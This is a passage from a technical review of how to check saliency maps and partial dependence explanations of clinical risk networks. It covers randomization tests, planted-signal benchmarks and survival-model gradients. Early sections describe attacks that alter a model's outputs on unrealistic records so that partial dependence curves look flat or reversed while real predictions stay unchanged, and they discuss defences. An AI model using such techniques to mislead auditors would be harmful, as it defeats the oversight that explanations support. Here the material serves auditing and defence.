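Their most striking clinical examples use a support vector machine, which is not a neural network. By altering only resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, they made the predicted risk of a heart attack appear to rise or fall with age. They also made the model appear to treat men and women alike, or very differently. The altered data looked similar to the original, with an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.021 to 0.027 (identical distributions have a distance of 0). If that average includes the unaltered columns, the distance for the altered ones is larger.

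A later experiment in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* used a neural network that predicts diabetes, with data on 768 people. Altering just two other inputs could drastically change the partial dependence in most cases tried. The same attack was much less effective on a synthetic dataset, so vulnerability varies by task.

### Flat and reversed cells

An attacker who flattens the partial dependence curve turns its cell in the slope map blank, and reversing the curve gives the cell the opposite colour. In the two-visit example, adding the term for large improvements and setting g to 0.125 changes the earlier visit's slope from −0.03 to zero, but changes hardly any patient's predicted risk. The map would then look as if the earlier visit had no effect on the network's predictions.

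The abrupt switch in Xin and colleagues' system might make it detectable. The slope of a partial dependence curve normally equals the average gradient over the recombined records. But the system's prediction jumps when changing an input makes a record start to look artificial. The curve includes these jumps but the gradients don't, so the curve's slope would differ from the average gradient. A developer could avoid this by training a single smooth network to imitate the whole system. Xin and colleagues mention retraining as an option, though it gives less control over the curve.

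No one seems to have published an attack on partial dependence in a network that predicts risk from repeated clinical measurements. The heart disease and diabetes data have one row per patient. The closest recent work, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), alters a single time series so that a fixed classifier changes its prediction while the explanation resembles one the attacker chose. This is a different threat from a misleading average over many patients.

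Xin and colleagues' attack might be easier on a network like MATCH-Net. After carry-forward imputation, a missing value always equals the one before it, except for the copies at the start of a record. If the plotting software changes a cell that the mask still marks as missing, it will differ from the value before it. A simple rule could detect this mismatch without mistaking any real patient for an artificial one. Hippocampal volume is missing at nearly half of the time steps, so the rule would catch many recombined records.

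### What this implies about honest models

Xin and colleagues' attack proves that a model's predictions for real patients do not determine its partial dependence. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* gives the corresponding bound for two models, F and G:

|PD of F − PD of G| ≤ the largest difference between F and G on any possible input

A partial dependence plot averages a model's predictions over inputs that include combinations of features no real patient could have. Two networks can make the same predictions for every patient in a hospital and still have very different partial dependence curves, because matching on those patients doesn't limit how much the networks differ on other inputs.

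Xin and colleagues had to build a classifier to find the unrealistic records and then calculate the substitute predictions that would produce a chosen curve. Ordinary training does not optimize for a flat curve, so their result does not show that it produces such networks. An ordinarily trained network's predictions for impossible patients may be poor, but they usually continue the patterns it learned from real patients, and sometimes do so accurately, as in Borgonovo and colleagues' simulation.

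Huang and Hooker suggest in *When AI Transparency Backfires* that interpretability tools can also mislead without anyone intending it. They are right, but the evidence comes from studies such as Apley's of extrapolation in ordinary models, rather than from the attack.

Partial dependence curves from similarly accurate models differ in some comparisons and largely agree in others. *Performance is not enough* (2023) presents a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network that each explain 72.9% of the variation in the test data. Their curves clearly differ, although no attacker was involved. This may be partly because of extrapolation and partly because equally accurate models can make different errors on real records. Xin and colleagues' system is a more extreme case because it keeps most individual predictions the same. In an example about the energy efficiency of buildings,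 *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) found that 90% of the best model's curve lay within the confidence band for a group of similarly accurate models.

The attacks therefore don't show how the network behind the MATCH-Net map treats impossible patients. They also give no reason to suspect that Jarrett and colleagues manipulated anything. Finding that retrained networks produce different maps would be stronger evidence of a problem than the attacks are.

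### Defences

Xin and colleagues recommend plotting the individual curves that make up the average, one for each patient. In the simplest version of their attack, every artificial-looking record with the same age receives the same substitute, so many individual curves would run along a single line and jump where they join or leave it. A more careful attacker could vary the substitutes to hide this.

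*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends individual curves for honest models too. A map makes this laborious, since MATCH-Net's inputs fill 110 cells.

Xin and colleagues also advise checking the correlations between inputs. Strong correlations are a warning sign, but the attack can also work when they are weak. In their simulation with six inputs, correlations of only 0.3 left enough unrealistic input combinations for it to succeed.

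Counting the realistic recombined records would be a better check. Neither group proposes it, but it follows from the calculation of the substitutes. If 30% of the recombined records at some value are unrealistic, an attacker can place the average risk anywhere in a range 30 percentage points wide, because each prediction can be anything from 0 to 1. In the two-visit example, if a record counts as realistic when its two scores differ by no more than one unit, about 48% of recombined records are unrealistic, compared with 0.16% of real ones. The predictions for realistic patients therefore constrain the height of the curve only loosely. The count shows how far an attack could move the curve, but not whether one has occurred. It also requires a definition of "realistic", which is harder to choose for 110 cells than for two.

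Xin and colleagues also suggest comparing the model with an additive one, which adds up a separate effect for each input. If the additive model is about as accurate, a hospital could use it instead and avoid most of the problem.

Huang and Hooker advise auditors to look at predictions for real groups of people, such as different age bands. This would expose an insurer whose age curve is flat but whose prices rise with age. But a mismatch between the curve and the group predictions doesn't prove manipulation, because the slope and the difference between groups can have opposite signs even in a model that wasn't built to mislead, as in the two-visit example. Averaging the gradients over real records is a more direct comparison, because it changes one input at a time, as the partial dependence plot does.

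An auditor who averages over real records needs data they can trust. Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor never sees the original data, so their attack should fail if the auditor obtains those data independently and recalculates the curve. Checking the supplied dataset one column at a time would be less reliable, because an attacker can also change which values occur together. Using another hospital's patients would also be inconclusive, since curves can differ between groups of patients even without manipulation.

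Baniecki and colleagues suggest that developers run the attack on their own models to see how far the curves can move. They advise running it several times, because separate runs can produce opposite curves. They also conclude that partial dependence is unsuitable for explaining very complex models. That conclusion seems too broad, given how much the results varied between tasks, but it is a good reason to report such a test alongside a saliency map from a large network.

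None of these checks would reliably detect a developer who trains many legitimate models and publishes the one with the most convenient explanation. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) automated this search for Shapley values. For inputs whose explanations could be changed, a guided search was on average three times as fast as random sampling. Datasets were more vulnerable when their inputs carried overlapping information, as successive clinic visits do. The published model would contain no hidden classifier and the data would be genuine, so an auditor would need to know how many other models the developer had tried.

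## Randomization tests of saliency maps

Xin and colleagues changed a model's explanation while keeping almost all of its predictions for real records the same. In a randomization test, a researcher instead replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes. If the MATCH-Net map looked the same after every weight was randomized, it could not be showing what the network had learned from patients.

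### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests for image classifiers. Researchers often chose explanation methods by how appealing the pictures looked. This is a poor guide because an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without using any classifier, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

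In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and computed a new map. They then randomized the next layer as well, and so on back to the input, computing a new map each time. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. If a method gives similar maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, the maps do not show how images relate to their labels.

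The networks were Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and several small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The researchers compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, both with and without the signs of the pixel values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps. On each measure, 1 means a perfect match.

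| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the output with each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map from the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Gradients multiplied by the pixel values | Depended on the measure |

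Adebayo and colleagues plot the similarities as curves and give no table of values. They report that the maps from the two guided methods did not change, however much of the network they scrambled. For Integrated Gradients, the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the other measures stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they scrambled several blocks of layers. This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, so a black pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 from any network.

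### Criticism of the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Guided Backpropagation may have failed the randomization test because of the choice of task rather than a flaw in the method. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, in which case a correct map would highlight the digit for both networks.

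Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network does. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them set the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and for the trained network it highlighted the photograph that determined the label. They showed this with example maps and did not measure how similar the maps were. They accept that an explanation should depend on the network, but they suspect that the randomization test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

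The results also depend on the type of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) scrambled an image classifier and a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Integrated Gradients kept the structure of the image, but its scores for the words in a review changed after the first layer was scrambled. Leaving out the multiplication by the input cut the SSIM for images by almost half. Researchers often rescale clinical covariates to an average of 0, so this multiplication would leave an average patient's map nearly blank whatever the network had learned.

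Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that random noise scores extremely well. SSIM contains the factor

(2 × covariance of the two patches + C) / (variance of patch A + variance of patch B + C)

where C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is tiny and the maps count as very different. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which partly explains their good results in 2018.

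The other problem is that scrambling from the output backwards leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output respond to it, and a faithful map should stay blank there. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence after scrambling. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem which implies that, when the strong group's randomly weighted sum is positive, the weak group's sum exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

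Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation beat plain gradients on this test. They conclude that randomization can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* reports a similar pattern in simulated brain recordings. Three methods that were among the best at locating the simulated signal on the scalp were also among those whose maps changed least when the researchers shuffled the labels or scrambled the weights.

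### Repairs, and disagreement between similarity measures

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues test two fixes they first proposed in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The "smooth" version averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. Plain gradients then look worse, because their maps before and after scrambling are more alike.

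The "efficient" version scrambles the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, as a share of its original disorder, instead of comparing two maps directly. Under this version, Guided Backpropagation ranks above plain gradients, the opposite of the 2018 result.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests' reliability by checking whether each test's results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the two repairs scored highest in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. The original test scored 0.52 to 0.69 and the repairs 0.53 to 0.74, all well below the perfect score of 1. Every method's explanations changed to some degree after scrambling, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

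The result can still depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the researchers scrambled the last three layers, but an SSIM of about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical images, a map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full scrambling, which suggests a clear failure, but the rank correlation was negative and the top tenth of image patches overlapped no more than expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation instead of SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism of SSIM. Rank correlation suits a clinical grid, which has no meaningful edges or patches, but a map of random noise can pass the test because its rank correlation with any other map is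 about zero.

### A sanity score for time series

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, adapted the weight test to measurements over time. They scramble the network's L layers cumulatively from the output, and compare the map with the original after each step:

sanity score = −(1/N) × Σ over N records of [(1/L) × Σ over L steps of SSIM(original map, map after that step)]

A higher score is better. If the SSIM for a three-layer network is 0.6, 0.3 and 0 after the three steps, the score is −0.3. A method that returned random noise would score better, at about 0.

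The study ran 729 experiments with nine explanation methods on six public classification datasets and one set of recordings from an electric screwdriver. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients had high sanity scores, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had low ones. Integrated Gradients had done poorly on this measure with images.

Löffler and colleagues also scored the maps on five other qualities, including faithfulness, measured by altering the highest-ranked inputs, and robustness to small changes in the data. They report that the six scores are independent, based on weak correlations between pairs. Weak correlations don't prove independence, but they do mean that we can infer little about the other qualities from a good sanity score. Guided Grad-CAM, for example, scored poorly on sanity but above average on one of the two versions of the faithfulness measure. No method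 scored well on every quality across all six classification datasets. In one example, random maps scored well on sanity and got 0.57 for faithfulness, high enough to make the researchers doubt the other methods' faithfulness scores too.

None of these datasets contains hospital records. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) introduces an explanation method for time series and applies it to intensive-care data. The method passes the paper's weight-randomization test, which uses rank correlation.

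### Why a map of partial-dependence slopes passes so easily

Guided Backpropagation can fail a randomization test because it alters the gradients as they pass back through the network. Partial dependence uses only the network's outputs, so if scrambling the weights changes the outputs, it normally changes the slopes too. In the two-visit example, the slopes are the formula's weights, −0.03 and +0.05, so replacing the weights with random numbers replaces the map with the same numbers.

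Any method that reads off a network's outputs in this way will pass, including one that gives a misleading picture of real patients. The two-visit formula shows three faults that the test would miss:

- Correlated inputs. A reader may still take the negative early cell to mean that patients with poor early scores are safer.
- Extrapolation. The maps with and without the extra term for large improvements have opposite signs at the earlier visit, and both pass.
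- Unstable training. When copied scores leave the weights undetermined, the map from any training run would pass. A map that changes with every run is especially unlikely to resemble the map of a scrambled network.

A map built using Xin and colleagues' method to mislead would also pass both randomization tests, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats them as necessary but not sufficient.

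Scrambling a model's weights can preserve the size of an effect even when it changes the sign. If Lee and colleagues rescaled the covariates in their cystic fibrosis ranking, the rare Gram-negative infection may span about three times as many standard deviations as lung function. With random weights of similar size, it would then typically have about three times as much influence. The test could be quite informative for this ranking, because if rare covariates still ranked near the top by size after scrambling, the ranking would partly reflect the scale of the inputs.

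### A fuller protocol for a clinical network

A more demanding check would require the map to change when the network is ruined and to stay much the same when the network is retrained properly. Noise would fail the second requirement. For a network like MATCH-Net, the steps could be:

1. Fix the recipe for the map, including the prediction horizon, the treatment of the missing-value mask and the method of fitting slopes. Use the same patients' records to calculate every map.
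2. Scramble all the weights 20 times and calculate 20 maps. This needs no training.
3. Shuffle the outcomes among patients and retrain the network, 20 times.
4. Retrain on the real data with 20 random seeds.
5. Draw 20 new samples of patients with replacement, and retrain on each.
6. Calculate the rank correlation of each new map with the original, keeping the signs, and count how often each cell is negative.

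When outcomes are shuffled, a patient's whole outcome history, including the point of censoring, should move to another patient with a similar length of follow-up, because windows from the same patient overlap. Adebayo and colleagues' threshold of 95% training accuracy is also useless here. Only about 2% of MATCH-Net's windows are positive, so a network that always predicts "no diagnosis" is about 98% accurate.

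The shuffled runs also show how large a slope can arise when the covariates carry no information about the outcome. If networks trained on shuffled data often gave Gram-negative infection an influence of −0.029 or lower, its third place in the cystic fibrosis ranking would mean very little.

Retraining matters because uncertainty about a map has more than one source. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) shows that the partial dependence curve of a random forest trained on 100 records varies with the records used to compute it, and also when researchers refit the forest on new data. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes the explanation of one fixed model from the average explanation over refitted models. It describes confidence intervals for the average, which is the explanation required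 to support a claim about what convolutions learn.

Here is an invented map with six cells. Each value is the change in predicted risk, in percentage points, when the measurement gets worse by one standard deviation. The last four columns each show one run.

| Cell | Original | New seed | New sample of patients | Scrambled weights | Shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, early | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
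| Memory, late | +5.0 | +3.1 | +4.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Hippocampus, early | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Hippocampus, late | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Ventricles, early | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Ventricles, late | +2.0 | +1.4 | +2.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Rank correlation with original | | 0.77 | 0.89 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

The 0.77 is the correlation between the two maps' rankings of the six cells, from lowest to highest. Early memory moves from first to third and early ventricles from third to first, while the other cells keep their ranks. The squared differences in rank add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 8 / (6 × 35) = 0.77.

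By rank correlation, the two properly trained networks resemble the original and the two ruined ones don't, but this measure can miss the change that matters for the MATCH-Net interpretation. Both negative early cells turned positive with the new seed, and the correlation stayed high because the late cells are still the largest.

Single runs are also unreliable. With six cells, the correlation between two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a scrambled network could easily reach 0.5 by luck. A map with 110 cells is steadier, but neighbouring cells are not independent. Suppose that 20 runs of each kind give these results:

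| Comparison | Median rank correlation with original | Runs with a negative early memory cell |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights | 0.02 | 11 of 20 |
| Shuffled outcomes | 0.05 | 9 of 20 |
| New seeds | 0.80 | 12 of 20 |
| New samples of patients | 0.72 | 11 of 20 |

The general pattern, in which late measurements count for more than early ones, is then reproducible and comes from training on real outcomes. The sign of the early memory cell is nearly random, so it is not evidence that such networks respond to decline. If the cell were negative in 19 of the 20 runs with new seeds and 18 of the 20 with new patients, its sign would be a stable result of this way of training. It could still depend on the penalty on large weights or on impossible records, as in the two-visit example.

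*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* uses similar reference points for photographs of cattle. The ceiling is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained output layers, and the floor is the agreement with the map of a different image of the same class. The researchers judge a scrambled network's map by where its correlation falls between the two. An average map has no second patient for comparison, but the ruined networks can provide the floor instead.

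### Clinical studies so far

No published clinical study seems to have run this protocol, or either of the original tests, on partial-dependence slopes. Clinical researchers use the weight test on other kinds of map. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applies it to 200 chest X-rays using rank correlation, and *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* calls it a minimum requirement.

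The closest precedent is *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), which combines scrambled weights with several random seeds. It examines 12 explanation methods on electrocardiograms, using 873,710 recordings. The researchers trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, and the average area under the ROC curve was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. For most methods, however, the maps from networks that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.41 to 0.65.

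SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most consistent method, with a correlation of 0.82 between seeds. It was also one of three methods whose maps still somewhat resembled the originals after Arends and colleagues scrambled the whole network. Part of its consistency may therefore come from the shape of a heartbeat or the structure of the network rather than from what the networks learned. To save computing time, Arends and colleagues scrambled only one network, which was trained to detect atrial fibrillation.

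They did not resample patients, but an earlier brain-imaging study did. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* compares saliency maps over 20 runs, each with a new random selection of people for training and testing. Every part of the protocol therefore has a precedent in published work on medical data, except shuffled outcomes, which the EEG simulation covers. Applying the full protocol to MATCH-Net would take about 60 training runs.

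## Synthetic data with known important inputs

A saliency map can pass every randomization test and still highlight the wrong cells. The right cells are unknown in real patient data, so experimenters can test the map on synthetic data instead. They generate artificial records in which the outcome depends only on certain cells, train a network on the records, and check whether the map highlights those cells.

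This test can mislead because a trained network may not use the cells the experimenter planted. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both carried the signal. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects at the edge. A map that left the centre blank would describe this network correctly, but a comparison with the planted objects would count the blank centre as an error.

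*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) warns against assuming that a network uses planted inputs unless it needs them to reach its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the weights by hand. Their main example is a 17-layer network that counts pixels of particular colours, so they know exactly which pixels affect its output. They use such networks only to catch bad methods, because a method that explains a hand-built network correctly may still fail on a trained one.

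### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, planted signals in records with 50 covariates and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. They filled the cells with background noise from one of seven random processes. Some of these processes generate each value independently of the previous one, while others make it depend heavily on the previous one. The covariates are independent of one another. They then added 1 to the cells chosen to carry the signal in positive-class records and subtracted 1 from those cells in negative-class records.

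The 70 datasets pair each of ten layouts of planted cells with each of seven kinds of noise. In the "middle box" layout, the planted cells form a block covering more than 35% of the record. Other layouts use a smaller block, move the block from record to record, or plant the signal in only a few time steps or a few covariates. In two layouts, the class depends on the position of the planted cells rather than on their sign.

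The researchers trained two kinds of recurrent network, a temporal convolutional network (as in MATCH-Net) and a transformer, which compares all time steps with one another. They applied ten saliency methods to each and included random scores for comparison. Six of the methods use gradients, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Three replace or shuffle inputs, and one estimates Shapley values by sampling.

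To score a map, Ismail and colleagues select the highest-ranked cells that together hold a given share of its total saliency. Precision is the part of the selected saliency that falls on planted cells. Recall is the part of the planted cells' saliency that the selection includes. The researchers repeat this for shares from 0 to 100% and report the area under each curve. These are the areas for the temporal convolutional network:

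| Method | Precision, middle box | Recall, middle box | Precision, moving box | Recall, moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with two-step rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Deep SHAP is a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks. The paper's table does not include the random scores. If the areas are simple averages, a random map's precision should be close to the share of planted cells, which is more than 0.35 for a full-sized box. The plain gradient would then be no better than chance. Ismail and colleagues concluded that many results were similar to random saliency. They found no clear winner among the saliency methods, and the kind of network mattered more than the method.

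The recall figures are harder to use because, by the printed definition, a random map and a perfect map would both have an area under the recall curve of about 0.5. A random map spreads its saliency evenly, so a selection holding 30% of all the saliency also holds about 30% of the planted cells' saliency. A perfect map puts all its saliency on planted cells, so its recall for such a selection is also 30%.

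Low precision may also be partly due to the networks. Ismail and colleagues report results only for networks that are more than 95% accurate, but a network could pass this threshold while ignoring almost all of the planted cells. With independent noise and a fixed box, a classifier that adds up k planted cells is right with probability Φ(√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three cells are therefore enough for 95.8% accuracy, and the middle box contains more than 875.

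### The right time and the wrong covariate

The benchmark's best-known finding is that the methods usually identified the informative time steps but not the informative covariates within them. They tended to highlight nearly every covariate at those steps, so their recall for covariates was very high and their precision very low.

The quality of a gradient map seems to depend on how the network receives the data. When Ismail and colleagues treated the whole record as an image and gave it to an ordinary convolutional network, the gradient map separated planted cells from the rest. They also fed images of handwritten digits to the temporal network, either as one series of 784 steps or as 28 series of 28 steps. The maps were readable with one series but poor with 28. The paper does not establish the exact mathematical cause.

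Part of the cause may be that a temporal network combines all the covariates at a step before it does anything else. Suppose its first layer has a single unit, which computes 1.0 × memory + 0.8 × hippocampal volume at every visit. If the output's gradient with respect to this unit is 0.1 at month 0 and 5 at month 12, the cells have these gradients:

| | Month 0 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.10 | 5 |
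| Hippocampus | 0.08 | 4 |

This network responds to hippocampal volume at month 12, so the map is faithful in showing it, although that cell would look like a serious error if the experimenter had planted the signal only in the month-12 memory score. A network with many units can separate the covariates better, though it still applies the same first-layer weights at every step. A dark column in a clinical map may therefore mean only that the network is sensitive to data from that visit, and some covariates in the column may not be useful.

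### Two-step rescaling

Ismail and colleagues concluded that time steps and covariates should have separate scores. Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any saliency method:

1. Compute the ordinary map.
2. Set all the covariates at one time step to zero and compute the map again. The sum of the absolute changes across all cells is that step's time score. Repeat for every step.
3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one covariate to zero and compute the map again. The sum of the absolute changes is the covariate's score at that step. At all other steps the covariate scores are zero.
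4. Multiply each covariate score by the time score.

In the third step, the paper's text describes setting a single cell to zero, but the notation in its algorithm sets the covariate's whole row to zero, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two.

For plain gradients, rescaling raised precision from 0.328 to 0.381 on the middle box and from 0.229 to 0.326 on the moving box. Ismail and colleagues also replaced the selected cells with fresh background noise. On the moving box, the network's accuracy averaged about 95% across replacement levels when they selected cells using plain gradients, and 84% when they used rescaled gradients. Rescaling improved most other methods too, but did not clearly improve SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP.

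The drawback is computing time. Without a threshold, a record of 50 by 50 cells needs 2,550 maps, while MATCH-Net's 22 covariates and five steps would need 115. A faster version gives each covariate one score for the whole record. It needs only 100 and 27 maps, but it cannot show that memory matters at one visit and the hippocampus at another.

Rescaling is poorly suited to the questions about the MATCH-Net map. It takes absolute values, so it cannot confirm that an early cell is negative. It also measures how much the map changes when an input is removed, and the gradients of a linear formula never change. Rescaling the gradients of the two-visit formula would therefore return zero for both visits, although the formula uses both.

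Later tests on the same kind of data did not clearly reproduce the gain. Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, generated 120 datasets by the 2020 recipe, half with one covariate and half with several. They trained convolutional and recurrent networks and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. The methods without rescaling were slightly better at ranking planted cells highest. Rescaling had mixed effects on the share of total saliency on planted cells. With one covariate, for example, it improved plain gradients but made Gradient SHAP worse. All the methods did worse with several covariates, and none was best overall.

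*TempShap* (2026) still cites the 2020 finding about times and covariates as a weakness of saliency methods. Tests with planted signals remain common. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses one because such a test can score an explanation without altering any inputs. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) varies the signal's position between records so that a network cannot use position as a shortcut. Baer (2026) says in *xaitimesynth* that each study still builds its data from scratch. Baer's software package provides shared data generators and scores.

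### Simulated patients for survival networks

The 2020 benchmark has no censoring or prediction horizon. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, by Langbein, Koenen and Wright, studies a setting closer to that of a risk network. The paper's networks return the probability of surviving beyond each time t, so each covariate gets a curve of scores over t instead of a single score.

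The researchers generate survival times from a hazard, which is the momentary risk of the event among people who have not yet had it. In their main test it is

h(t) = 0.15 × √t × exp(−3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 2.4x₃ + 6x₁ log t)

A fourth covariate, x₄, has no effect. The terms with x₁ add up to x₁ × (6 log t − 3), which is negative at first and positive after t = 1.65. A high x₁ therefore protects people early and harms them later, like a cancer drug that works until the tumour becomes resistant. The survival probability depends on all the risk so far, so the early benefit to survival lasts beyond t = 1.65. For a person with the average x₁ of 0.5, a slightly higher value improves the chance of survival until about t = 2.1 and reduces it afterwards.

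Langbein and colleagues simulated 10,000 people, trained three networks on 9,500 of them and tested on the other 500. The concordance index in the table is the share of comparable pairs of people for which the network correctly predicts who has the event first.

| Network | Can a covariate's effect on the hazard reverse over time? | Concordance index | Do the gradients show the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
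| DeepSurv | No | 0.860 | No |
| CoxTime | Yes | 0.850 | Yes |
| DeepHit | Yes | 0.805 | Yes |

DeepSurv assumes that a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times, so it cannot represent the reversal. It still ranked people best, and CoxTime was only just ahead of it on a measure that also takes account of the predicted probabilities. The gradients revealed that DeepSurv had the wrong kind of effect for x₁, but the accuracy scores did not. A method that simply reproduced the pattern in the data would have shown the reversal for all three networks, so its absence from DeepSurv's gradients is good evidence that the gradients describe the network.

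The evidence is narrow, though, because the gradient curves are for two randomly chosen people, and the paper does not report how often the gradients had the right sign across the test set. The gradients also matched the known effects in a simpler simulation without time-dependent effects. For both people shown, they showed a negative effect on survival for the harmful covariate, a stronger positive effect for the protective one, and almost no effect for the irrelevant one.

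### Sensitivity and contribution

The study also tested Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP(t). These methods divide a prediction, or its difference from a reference prediction, into contributions from each input, whereas a gradient measures the prediction's sensitivity to an input. GradSHAP(t) averages Integrated Gradients results over many references drawn from the data.

The three-patient formula from the first section shows the difference. Patient C has a memory score of 20, a hippocampal volume of 5 cm³ and a risk of 60%. Patient A has a risk of 0.8%, and the average risk of the three patients is 23.6%. The scores below are in percentage points of risk.

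| Method | Question about patient C | Memory score | Hippocampal volume | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How would the risk change with a slightly higher value? | −12 per point | −20 per cm³ | |
| Gradient × Input | What makes up the risk of 60%? | −240 | −100 | −340 |
| Integrated Gradients, with A as reference | Why is the risk higher than A's? | +42.7 | +16.5 | +59.2 |
| GradSHAP, with all three patients as references | Why is the risk above average? | +27.0 | +9.4 | +36.4 |

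The gradients are negative because a higher memory score would lower C's risk. The contributions in the last two rows are positive because C's low score raises the risk. Memory score contributes more than hippocampal volume, although its gradient per unit is smaller, because C differs from A by eight points in memory score but only 2 cm³ in hippocampal volume.

Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the two predictions, here 60 − 0.8 = 59.2. GradSHAP scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Gradient × Input scores would add up to the prediction itself only if the formula were a straight line through zero. The result of −340 is nonsense because the formula curves and an input of zero would mean a patient with no memory score and no hippocampus. Langbein and colleagues warn that Gradient × Input can also mislead for survival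 curves, which are far from straight.

The same change of sign appears in the simulated data. In the simpler simulation, one person has a value of −0.435 for the harmful covariate. The gradient is negative because a higher value would reduce survival. Gradient × Input is positive at all times because this person's low value improves survival. The two curves measure different things, so their opposite signs don't mean that either method has failed.

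GradSHAP(t) also recovered the main features of the time-dependent simulation. For a person with a low x₁, the largest contributions came after t = 2, when a low value improves survival. With CoxTime, however, GradSHAP(t) attributed part of the effect of x₁ to other covariates, and the researchers suggest this happened because the network had not separated the effects properly. In another test with five covariates of steadily increasing strength, GradSHAP(t) mostly ranked them in the right order for all three networks. SurvLIME, which fits a simple survival model to predictions near one person, ranked them correctly less consistently.

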